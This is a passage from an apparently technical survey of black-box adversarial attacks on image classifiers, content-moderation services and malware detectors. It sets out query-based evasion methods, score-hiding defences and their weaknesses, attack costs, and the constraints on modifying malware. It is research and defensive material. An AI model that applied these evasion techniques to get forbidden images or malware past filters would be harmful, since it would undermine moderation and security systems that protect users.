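They also attacked two of Clarifai's content-moderation models and succeeded on 95.2% of the images they had chosen, with about 200 queries and one minute per image. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, shows one example in which the model's answer changed from "drug" with a confidence of 0.99 to "safe" with 0.96, while the forbidden content stayed clearly visible. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, which is a generous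 limit, so the 95.2% success rate may not carry over to imperceptible changes.

### Random directions

Ilyas and colleagues use natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that measures slopes along random directions instead of single pixels. In a targeted attack, the attacker follows the target class's score P and tries to raise it:

estimated gradient = (1/2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu_b) − P(x − σu_b)]·u_b, summed over b = 1, …, n

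Each u_b is a picture of random noise, and σ sets its strength. If adding the noise raises the score and subtracting it lowers it, the attacker moves in that direction, and moves further if the difference is large. Each pair of queries gives a little information about every pixel. In the tests, each estimate used 50 noisy copies of the image, or 25 pairs. The attacker then moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of the estimate, and clipped the result to the permitted range.

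Gradient estimates from confidence scores are very rough. In a 224-by-224 picture, exact slopes along 100 random directions give a cosine of about 0.026 with the true gradient (the square root of 100/150,528), only slightly better than the 0.02 from 100 labels at the boundary. Scores help mainly because the attacker can estimate the gradient anywhere, without first finding the boundary.

### Square Attack

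It is also possible to do without a gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which needs only one query per attempt. The version for L-infinity limits works like this:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each colour channel goes up or down by the full permitted amount, ε, at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random choice per colour channel.
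3. A query gives the new margin. The attacker keeps the square if the margin fell and discards it otherwise.
4. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. They start at 5% of the image's area, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture.

The attack changes squares of pixels because the first layer of many image networks slides small square filters over the picture, and a filter responds most strongly when the change covers all of it. With 36 pixels to change and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3-by-12 strip covers 10. The researchers prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, always covers the most positions for a given number of pixels. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

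They tested Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and at most 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, it never failed and needed a median of 11 queries. The closest competitor, SignHunter, needed 39, and Bandits, which estimates gradients, needed 136. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was 1, so the opening stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. These were untargeted attacks, which are much easier than the targeted ones that Ilyas and colleagues ran.

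Square Attack never estimates a gradient, so it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. On one adversarially trained MNIST model, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2.5, it reduced accuracy to 2.4%, compared with 36% for a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts.

### Three levels of access

Ilyas and colleagues tested attacks at three levels of output, with the service returning less information at each level. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, with a random target class for each picture and ε = 0.05. They used 1,000 pictures for the first two levels and 100 for the last.

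| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

An attacker who can see the confidence scores for all classes starts from the original image and uses natural evolution strategies (NES) to estimate which changes will raise the target class's score. At 50 queries per estimate, the median attack took about 230 steps. The whole attack used 2% of the queries that a single pixel-by-pixel estimate would take.

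The attacker cannot start that way when the service shows only the top few classes, because the target class is not among them and so has no visible score to improve. In this partial-information setting, Ilyas and colleagues start with a photograph of the target class and reduce its difference from the original image, as the marketplace seller does. At first they allow each pixel value to differ from the original by up to half the brightness range. They then alternate between tightening this limit slightly, which forces the picture closer to the original, and using NES to raise the target's score again. The target has to stay in the visible list throughout. If a step would push it out, they try a shorter one, and if even a very short step fails, they loosen the limit and tighten it more gradually afterwards. The search ends when the limit reaches 0.05 and the target class ranks first.

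When the classifier returns only labels, the attacker estimates a substitute for the missing score by adding faint random noise to the picture 50 times and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label. A picture well inside the target's region keeps the label more often than one near the edge, so this count rises and falls much as a score would. Each estimate takes 50 queries, which accounts for most of the increase from 49,624 queries to 2.7 million.

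The partial-information method also worked in an attack on a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision. The service returned a list of labels that varied in length, with scores that were not probabilities, and Google had not published the full set of labels. The attack used a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski" among other things, and the target label was "dog". It started from a photograph of a dog and produced a picture that looked like the skiers but had "dog" as its top label, with a score of 91%. The allowed change was 0.1, twice the limit in the laboratory tests. "Snow" was still on the list at 84%, so an operator who acts on any label in the list might not be fooled. This is one picture with no success rate, but it shows that the method can work with incomplete and unfamiliar scores.

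### Withholding and rounding scores

The simplest defence is to return only labels. Accuracy doesn't change, but users lose the confidence scores. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, consider that too great a loss, because users need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

Returning scores for only the top few classes gives limited protection. Bhagoji and colleagues note that an untargeted attack needs just the top two scores, so a top-five list is more than enough. In the targeted attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, hiding all scores but the top one raised the median number of queries about fourfold, and hiding that score as well multiplied it by another 54. The success rate fell by only nine percentage points in all. The factor of 54 is partly due to the early label-only method they used. HopSkipJump, a later label-only method, needs only 10,000 to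 20,000 queries by its developers' estimate, though for a different norm, and an attacker who knows that a service hides its scores will choose a method of that kind.

Rounding is a milder version of the same defence. If a service rounds to whole percentages, each score changes by at most half a percentage point, which hardly matters for calibration, and the label stays the same as long as the service picks it before rounding. Measuring one pixel at a time stops working because the attacker can't see small effects when scores of 0.7031 and 0.7034 both become 70%. Rounding also removes the detail that the logarithm would recover when the classifier is almost certain, since 0.9999 and 0.9960 both become 100%. But rounding doesn't hide the effect of a large square at full strength, which can move a score by several percentage points.

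Ilyas and colleagues did not test rounding, so its effect on the success rate has to be inferred. Rounding the scores can never slow an informed attacker more than withholding them does, because the attacker can always ignore the scores and use the labels. The noise trick should also work against rounding, since a rounded score varies gradually again when averaged over many slightly noisy copies of the input, but this requires more queries.

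### Reversing the apparent direction of progress

Chen and colleagues keep the scores but make them misleading. Their defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), adjusts the raw scores after the network has calculated them. The AAA-linear version divides the possible margins into intervals, by default 6 units long, and reverses the order of the margins within each one. In the interval from 0 to 6, a true margin of 5 becomes 1 and a margin of 4 becomes 2, so an attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise and discards the change.

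To keep the scores useful, AAA adjusts the raw scores so that their margin is close to the false margin and the top probability is close to a calibrated value. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network, AAA-linear reduced this error from 3.52% to 2.46%, and accuracy stayed at about 94.8%. The adjustment added about 0.15 milliseconds per image.

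After 2,500 queries of Square Attack with a limit of 8 brightness levels, the undefended network had an accuracy of 0.09% and the defended one 80.59%. On the images that the network originally classified correctly, AAA cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to about 15%. On an ImageNet network with half that limit, it cut the rate from 88% to 19%. AAA was less effective against QueryNet, which trains substitute models on the target's answers and reduced the defended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50%.

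An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can search in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81% to 57%. To counter this, they proposed AAA-sine, which makes the reported margin rise and fall in a smooth wave so that neither search direction keeps working. With AAA-sine, accuracy was about 76% against the same kind of attacker. They also argued that real attackers would not know which defence they faced and would need extra queries to find out.

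Neither argument held up well. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashbtani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested an attacker who changes direction whenever progress stops. On a CIFAR-10 network protected by AAA-sine, changing direction raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. The successful attacks used nearly 3,000 queries on average, compared with 115 for the ordinary Square Attack, so a test that stops at 100 queries would miss most of them. The attacker needs to know only that the defence may make the scores point the wrong way.

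### Breaking up the slope

*Dashed Line Defense* starts from the same weakness in AAA-sine. Any smooth stretch of the reported margin misleads an attacker moving in one direction but helps one moving in the other. The paper's defence, DLD, therefore cuts each interval into narrow strips. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls along an upper branch in every second strip and rises along a lower branch in the others. With the paper's experimental settings, DLD maps four margins in the interval from 0 to 6 as follows.

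| True margin | Reported by AAA-linear | Reported by DLD |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90 | 2.10 | 4.53 (upper) |
| 3.75 | 2.25 | 0.68 (lower) |
| 2.82 | 3.18 | 0.95 (lower) |
| 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.85 (upper) |

An attacker facing DLD who lowers the true margin from 3.90 to 3.75 sees a huge improvement in the reported value and keeps the change. Every smaller true margin in the interval has a higher reported value, so the attacker then rejects further progress unless a single change is big enough to leave the interval. Accepting increases instead works only until an image lands on the upper branch, where a higher reported value means a larger true margin.

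DLD never changes the label, so accuracy stays the same, but it has no calibration step, which makes the confidence scores less reliable. If only two classes matter, true margins of 3.90 and 3.75 both give a confidence of about 98%. DLD would report 99% for the first picture and 66% for the second, although the two could look identical. The paper limits the change in margin to one interval length but does not measure the calibration error.

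The experiments use 2,500 queries, ε = 0.05 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network classifies correctly. The table gives the success rates of four versions of Square Attack on a WideResNet-50.

| How the attacker accepts changes | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only improvements | 98.4% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 94.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
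| Accepts half of the worse results | 63.6% | 29.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
| Accepts worse results less often over time | 41.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |

The highest success rate in each column matters most, since an informed attacker will choose the best method. DLD is the best of the three defences here, but the strongest attack still succeeds 39.1% of the time against it, compared with 63.2% against AAA-sine and 77.8% against AAA-linear.

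A theorem in the same paper bounds the success of the ordinary search, even with unlimited queries, against a version of DLD that chooses the branch at random. If no step can change the true margin by 0.5 or more, and each branch is equally likely, the bound is 0.5 to the power 11, or about 0.05%. The measured 27.7% is far higher, probably because a large square can shift the margin by much more than 0.5 in one step. An attacker who repeats a query against the random version also soon sees both branches and can tell which is which. With equal odds, seeing both takes three queries on average (the paper gives five). The paper therefore recommends the fixed version.

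The fixed version depends on keeping its settings secret. *Dashed Line Defense* argues that an attacker cannot tell which branch a reported margin belongs to. But the two branches of an interval never overlap, so anyone who knows the interval length and the height at which the branches meet can work out the true margin. None of the four attackers in the table does this. Their results apply to attackers who know roughly how DLD works but not its settings. An operator who uses the published defaults reveals those settings.

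*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes a defence, GCD, that uses the network's own gradients to choose the false scores. GCD looks for probabilities whose apparent slope points away from the true one, without changing the label. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31%, while AAA-sine cut it to 43%. On an ImageNet transformer, an attacker who reverses direction when stuck succeeded on 30% of images with GCD and 41% with AAA-sine. The ordinary attack did slightly better against GCD, succeeding on 34% of images under an L-infinity limit. GCD also distorts the scores more than AAA does, moving an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, compared with 14 for AAA.

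Dashbtani and colleagues propose an alternative that multiplies all the raw scores by a new random factor for each query. Unlike noise added to inputs or features, this scaling never changes the label, because it keeps the scores in the same order. With factors between 0.5 and 10, it reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 100% to 60%, while the average calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0%. In a separate test, an attacker who averaged ten answers per picture raised the success rate from 40% to 55%.

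### Why label-only attacks get through

All these defences preserve the label, or very nearly so, so they offer little protection against attacks that use only labels. If a defence leaves the label of every input unchanged, a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump makes the same choices and ends with the same image. *Dashed Line Defense* puts label-only attacks outside its scope for this reason, and Chen and colleagues and Dashbtani and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Even Square Attack, which uses scores, relies partly on luck. If its opening stripes already change the label, the attack succeeds before the defence can mislead its search.

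A score defence can only push an attacker towards label-only methods, so its value depends on how much less effective those are. Chen and colleagues tested RamBo, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. RamBo should do about equally well against AAA, because AAA hardly affects labels. The table gives the network's accuracy after 2,500 queries.

| Permitted L2 change | RamBo, labels only | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA-linear |
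|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.78% | 18.75% | 92.63% |
| 1.0 | 94.74% | 2.22% | 90.01% |
| 1.5 | 94.10% | 0.31% | 82.38% |
| 2.0 | 69.50% | 0.02% | 72.99% |
| 2.5 | 10.38% | 0.01% | 63.46% |

Up to a change of 1.5, the label-only attack achieves almost nothing with this many queries, and AAA protects the model against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it. At 2.0, the attacker does slightly better by ignoring the scores. At 2.5, which is about 11 brightness levels if spread evenly over the picture, the model's accuracy is 63% against an attacker who trusts the false scores and about 10% against one who uses only labels. Chen and colleagues describe label-only attacks as too inefficient to be much of a threat, but their figures support that only for the smaller changes.

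## How many queries does an attack need, and who can afford them?

The median number of queries needed by the attacks described so far ranges from one, for Square Attack on VGG-16, to 2.7 million, for an early label-only attack with a chosen target class. Mathematicians can prove how many queries are enough to attack simple classifiers, but the useful numbers for deep networks come from experiments and depend heavily on the set-up.

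### What theory guarantees for simple filters

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to get a message past a filter with close to the fewest possible changes. Their main case is a linear filter, which gives each feature of a message a weight and flags the message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The spammer has an ideal message and a penalty for changing each feature, and the penalties for all the changes are added together.

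If the features are continuous quantities, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the weights. The argument has four steps:

1. The spammer takes one flagged and one accepted message and changes the features of the first, one at a time, to match the second. The label must switch at some point, and the feature that switched it must have a weight other than zero. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
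2. A binary search on that feature leads to a point very close to the decision boundary.
3. From there, the spammer changes each of the other features until the label switches. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight.
4. The spammer returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Changing one feature is enough because the total change is the sum of the changes to each feature. In the earlier example with two pixel values and the boundary x1 + 2·x2 = 5, raising x2 alone by 2.5 reaches the boundary with a total change of 2.5. Moving to (1, 2), the nearest point by straight-line distance, takes a total change of 3.

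Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word ever affects the label is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time solution is known. If every change counts equally, the spammer can still use polynomially many queries to find an accepted message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The search starts with an accepted message and repeatedly undoes a change or replaces two changes with one.

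These guarantees depend on the filter being linear. Lowd and Meek also describe a filter that accepts only two messages. A spammer who knows the less useful one can find the other only by luck or by trying every combination of words, and 50 words give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to any two-class classifier in which one class is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two members of the class stays inside it. These include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. Instead of learning the classifier's weights, the attacker narrows down the minimum cost of an accepted input. Suppose this minimum is between 1 and 1,000. The attacker tests the geometric mean, about 32, and continues with whichever part of the range contains the minimum.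 Seven such steps locate the minimum to within 10%.

Each step must check whether the classifier accepts any input with a cost of 32 or less. If the flagged class is convex and the cost is the sum of all the changes, the attacker only needs to query the inputs in which a single feature has gone up or down by 32. If the classifier flags all of these, convexity guarantees that it also flags every combination of smaller changes with the same total cost. This takes two queries per feature, so seven steps take at most 700 queries for 50 features. For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the limit is 2.1 million, so a polynomial number of queries can still be very large.

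Nelson and colleagues also show that an attacker can evade a classifier without reconstructing its decision boundary. Reconstructing a general convex boundary takes exponentially many queries in the number of features, but finding one small change to an input that evades the classifier does not.

Both papers assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the classifier never changes, and they don't consider whether anyone would notice the queries. The central assumption, that one side of the classifier's boundary is convex, generally fails for deep image networks. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) plotted slices through the boundaries of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and found many small fragments.

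### What theory rules out

A defender would prefer a lower bound, a number of queries below which every attack must fail. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) defines one for an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows everything except the particular training sample, including the learning algorithm, the correct label of every input and the data distribution. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets this attacker, with 99% probability, cause at least half the errors that someone with the trained model could cause.

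The number of queries an attack needs depends strongly on the learning algorithm. In one example, the two classes are parallel line segments in a plane. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, so its boundary zigzags according to the positions of those points. Knowing one stretch of the boundary helps an attacker little in predicting another, and Głuch and Urbanke prove that achieving a large enough share of the possible errors takes a number of queries proportional to the number of training points. If the classifier is a straight line, an attacker can find it by locating two of its points with two binary searches, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the training set.

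Another example is a small neural network that separates two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe, so roughly d² queries should be enough to attack it. The argument that at least on the order of d queries are necessary relies on a simplified model of the network's errors and partly on an unproved conjecture.

Neither bound helps much in estimating how many queries it takes to fool a modern network with a photograph. The examples are artificial, and the results give growth rates without the constants needed to calculate query counts. The definition also differs from the attacks in this report, because the attacker makes all the queries first and must then be able to alter any input without further queries, whereas the marketplace seller needs to get only one picture accepted. On VGG-16, Square Attack's opening stripes alone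 succeeded on at least half of the pictures, so a general lower bound for a single picture can't be much use there.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* attempts a guarantee for deep networks. It calculates how many random directions an attacker must try to find one that roughly matches the gradient, where each direction moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down at random. For an even chance of finding a direction with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker must try about 15 trillion, taking the constant in the theorem to be 1. The paper's own attack usually needs fewer than a hundred queries on much larger pictures, partly because an attack doesn't need to match the whole gradient. In earlier experiments where the attacker could see scores, getting the signs of the largest 20% to 30% of gradient components right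 was enough for success rates above 70%.

### How many queries recent label-only attacks use

Under an L-infinity limit, the attacks that have reduced queries the most change every pixel by the same amount, either up or down. RayS, from 2020, starts with a direction that raises every pixel value, then reverses the sign in one block of pixels at a time, using smaller and smaller blocks. It keeps a reversal if the decision boundary is closer in the new direction. Measuring that distance by binary search takes about ten queries.

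*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most measurements of the distance to the decision boundary. It compares two directions by trying both at the same strength. If only one fools the classifier, that direction is better, and the exact distances aren't needed. If both succeed, it reduces the strength, and if both fail, it increases it. If each direction succeeds independently with probability a, the probability that exactly one succeeds is 2a(1 − a), which is largest, at one half, when a is one half. The best strength to try is therefore the median distance to the boundary. A comparison then takes two attempts on average, or four queries. In the experiments, the version of ADBA that aims for the median used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

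The 2026 attack, DPAttack, also improves the starting direction. It splits the picture into small blocks and measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies, from smooth shading to fine texture. It then generates noise with the same pattern, which takes no queries because the attacker already has the picture. On ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance to the boundary in such a direction was 0.069, already close to the usual limit of 0.05. The usual starting points gave 0.32 to 0.53. The search then groups neighbouring pixels with the same sign, which leaves 6,000 to 20,000 groups to adjust instead of 150,000 separate values.

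The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at that limit, all from the DPAttack experiments, with 200 pictures per test.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
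| Median queries, 5,000 budget | 149 | 263 | 102 | 39 |

The medians cover only successful attacks, which makes HopSkipJump's median of 149 queries look far better than it is. HopSkipJump is also at a disadvantage because the comparison sets a fixed L-infinity limit. Random searches tend to be better at staying within such a limit, while methods that estimate gradients, such as HopSkipJump, tend to be better at making a change as small as possible.

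The DPAttack column is for a version that chooses its block size separately for each picture, which takes about 15 queries. A version with a fixed block size succeeded on 37% of pictures within 10 queries, but the researchers had picked the size that worked best on average. A real attacker would need extra queries to find that size.

A few difficult pictures account for many of the queries an attack uses. Against a large CLIP model, a network trained on images with captions, DPAttack succeeded on every picture with a budget of 40,000 queries. The median was 103 queries and the average 1,555. An attacker who can choose among several pictures can give up on the difficult ones. If an attack succeeds on 55% of pictures within 50 queries, and the outcomes are independent, a seller with three photographs of the pistol has a 91% chance of getting at least one past the filter within 150 queries.

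Adversarially trained networks, whose training included adversarial examples, were much harder to fool. With 1,000 queries, the fixed version of DPAttack fooled one such ImageNet network on 50.5% of pictures and a CIFAR-10 network on 22.5%. ADBA reached 45% and 20%. A more efficient search helps little when many pictures have few adversarial examples within the allowed amount of change.

The same researchers attacked four commercial image-labelling services at the limit of 0.05.

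| Service | ADBA success | DPAttack success | DPAttack median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 21 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 23 |

These counts are very low for services that anyone can sign up for. However, the attacks were untargeted, and on a service with thousands of overlapping labels, the new top label could mean nearly the same thing as the old one. To get an image of a pistol past a filter, an attacker has to remove every forbidden label.

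They also tested DPAttack, with a budget of 100 queries, against Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. Blacklight detected the ordinary version in more than three-quarters of attacks. A version with randomised queries was never detected and succeeded on 43% of images. Blacklight detected the rival attacks in 95% to 100% of cases, but the researchers describe no randomised versions of them, so the comparison favours DPAttack.

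### Why counts from different papers disagree

ADBA's median on ResNet-50 is 102 queries in these experiments but 339 in those by Wang and colleagues, with the same norm and the same limit. RayS shows a similar gap, with medians of 263 and 721. Since both attacks needed only about a third as many queries in these experiments, the most likely explanation is an easier target. The two teams used different pictures and may have used differently trained copies of the network. Comparing DPAttack's 39 from one paper with ADBA's 339 from the other would make DPAttack seem nearly nine times as efficient, but the direct comparison gives a factor of 2.6.

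Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query attacks under a single protocol to make the results comparable. The results depended heavily on the network. Attacks on two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, generally needed more queries and succeeded less often than attacks on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Some pictures also resisted every attack or needed a very large number of queries. Plots of the boundaries suggest that these pictures lie unusually far from any other class. The averages were nevertheless stable across five different sets of 1,000 pictures.

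With only 200 pictures, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. In the DPAttack experiments, HopSkipJump's success rate falls from 23% to 21% when the budget rises from 3,000 to 5,000 queries. A larger budget cannot make an attack worse, so the fall must come from variation between runs. Such variation could explain the gap between ADBA and DPAttack at 500 queries, but the gap at 50 queries is much too large.

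Attackers in different papers may also have different resources. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that researchers often compare a new method with older ones that assume less knowledge. One such method, ODS-RGF, uses four substitute models to guide its queries and averaged 1,242 queries, while Square Attack, which uses no substitute models, averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four models in a simple way. They first built adversarial examples on the substitutes, and ran Square Attack only on the images for which these didn't transfer. The average fell to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, so the advantage of ODS-RGF came from its extra resources.

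The attacker's goal can matter more than any of this. In targeted tests by Suya and colleagues, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images with 10,000 queries, whereas attacks with access to all the scores succeeded almost every time. DPAttack's developers leave targeted attacks to future work, because their method of choosing a starting direction doesn't steer the image towards a particular class. An intruder who has to pass as a specific employee therefore cannot count on succeeding with 39 queries.

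### Time and money

Google allowed 1,800 requests a minute to its vision service in 2019. The table converts query counts into time at that rate, and into money at an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, untargeted, median | 39 | 1.3 seconds | 4 cents |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, good result by eye | 1,000 | 33 seconds | $1 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted, upper estimate | 20,000 | 11 minutes | $20 |
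| Boundary Attack, run until it converges | 1.2 million | 11 hours | $1,200 |
| Early label-only attack, targeted, median | 2.7 million | 25 hours | $2,700 |

A criminal who expects a large return from one picture could afford even the most expensive of these attacks. Someone who needs thousands of pictures could easily afford the first, but would find the last two far too expensive. Charging a price per query that customers tolerate will therefore not stop an efficient attack.

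Limits on accounts can be much stricter than limits on a paid interface. A marketplace has no reason to let a seller upload 1,800 photographs a minute. If it allows ten a day, 39 queries take four days, 1,000 take more than three months and 1.2 million take over 300 years. The seller could open more accounts, so the effective limit depends on how hard it is to open one. Nelson and colleagues describe a spammer who opens an account with a public email provider and sends test messages to it. Other attackers have a copy of the classifier on their own machine and can query it as often as they like. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model inside an encrypted enclave, which the attacker can run but not inspect.

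### Queries that get flagged

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that counting all queries equally is a misleading way to measure how hard an attack is to carry out. When a system is built to catch forbidden content, a query that it flags can get the attacker's account slowed down or suspended, while one that it accepts looks like ordinary use. An attack that makes few queries can therefore still be hard to carry out if most of them are flagged.

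The attacks described so far often trigger the forbidden label. A search that starts at the original picture or program gets that label on every query until it succeeds. HopSkipJump starts with an accepted picture, but it probes both sides of the boundary, and about half the probes are labelled "pistol". A run of 1,000 queries would then mean roughly 500 refused uploads. If the marketplace suspends a seller after ten refusals, the seller needs about 50 accounts for a single picture.

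An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries in total. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere along a line divided into 1,000 small steps. A binary search finds it in 10 queries, of which about five will be flagged on average. An attacker limited to one flagged query has to start on the unflagged side and move one step at a time, which can take nearly 1,000 queries. If two flagged queries are allowed, the attacker can take long steps until the first is flagged, then single steps from the last unflagged point, and needs at most 45 queries.

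Penalties for flagged queries and limits on all queries therefore work best together, because an attacker who avoids one is hindered more by the other. The penalties also affect honest users whose pictures the filter wrongly refuses, which limits how severe they can be. They have no effect on an attacker with a private copy of the model.

### What real attackers have done

The phishing study by Apruzzese and co-workers, which found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 uncertain ones, is some of the best evidence from a deployed system. The makers of those pages used simple edits such as blurring. Apruzzese and co-workers argue more generally that real attackers seldom compute gradients. Suya and colleagues cite them for the view that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate, and judge an attack by the total effort it takes.

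The study is strong evidence that simple changes work, and a good reason not to treat laboratory attacks as typical of everyday crime. It is weak evidence that attackers don't use the detector's answers, because it sampled only 4,600 pages about which the classifier was uncertain. That leaves out the pages the classifier confidently accepted, which are the most successful evasions, including any that came from a careful search. A finished page also reveals little about how its maker arrived at it. Someone who blurs a logo, sees that browsers still block the page and blurs it a little more is carrying out an incremental attack by hand, using perhaps five queries.

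An attacker's choice of method also depends on how much effort the alternatives take. Blurring a logo takes less effort than any search, as long as it works. If defenders train their detectors to recognise blurred and cropped logos, the next easiest method may well be a search, which now takes far less effort than it used to. Zheng and colleagues and Suya and colleagues have published collections of ready-made attacks, and the code for ADBA and DPAttack is also public. Label-only attacks never required computing a gradient, and they no longer require much expertise. Attackers' behaviour when these tools were slower and harder to use is therefore a poor guide to what they will do once the simple tricks stop working.

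## What changes when the input is a program instead of an image?

An attacker who modifies malware has to get the file past the detector and also keep it working. An image is still a valid picture after any of its pixels is brightened slightly, but changing the wrong byte in the password stealer makes it crash. It then can't steal passwords, even if the detector labels it benign.

### What a malware classifier reads

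Some malware classifiers read a file's raw bytes, and others classify a list of features extracted from the file. Static classifiers examine the file without running it, while behavioural ones record what the program does when it runs.

| Input | What the classifier reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Windows program | Raw bytes | MalConv, a neural network that reads the first megabyte |
| Windows program | Header fields, functions imported from the system, byte statistics | Decision trees with 2,381 features |
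| PDF document | Counts, sizes and positions of the document's parts, and its metadata | PDFrate, in a version with 135 features |
| PDF document | Which paths exist in the document's internal tree | Hidost, 6,087 yes-or-no features |
| Android app | Permissions, system functions called, network addresses | Drebin, often cut to 10,000 yes-or-no features |
| Running program | The sequence of requests it makes to the operating system | Behavioural detectors |

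When the input is a program, the numerical size of a change means little. Byte values are codes with no natural measure of distance, as *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) points out. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, for example, 116 can mean "jump if the two values are equal" and 117 "jump if they are not", so changing a byte by one can reverse a decision in the program. A large change can also leave a file's behaviour intact. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes a malicious PDF that grew from 36,028 to 503,739 bytes and still did the same damage. Its PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual alarm threshold of 0.5.

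### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two spaces an attacker can search. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that the classifier works with. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into its features x = φ(z).

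With images, an attacker can usually follow the gradient from the classifier's internal features back to the pixels, but most software features have no gradient back to the program. An attacker may calculate that switching off feature 812 would fool the detector, but feature 812 might be the network connection that the malware needs to send out stolen passwords. An attack that only edits the list of features hasn't produced any malware, and there may be no working program that matches the edited list.

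Pierazzi and colleagues give four constraints that an attack on real objects must meet:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker is able to make. Some attackers can only add material, for instance.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what it should, as judged by a chosen set of tests. Tests are necessary because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically.
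- **Plausibility** means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives automatic cleaning, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Meeting these constraints often changes features that the attacker didn't mean to change. Suppose a detector gives an app a score of 1.0 and flags anything above 0. Adding a calendar screen would by itself lower the score by 1.5, to −0.5, and the app would escape detection. But the code for that screen also requests the phone's location, which raises the score by 1.5, returning it to 1.0. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write the result as x + δ + η, where δ is the intended change and η is the side effects. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

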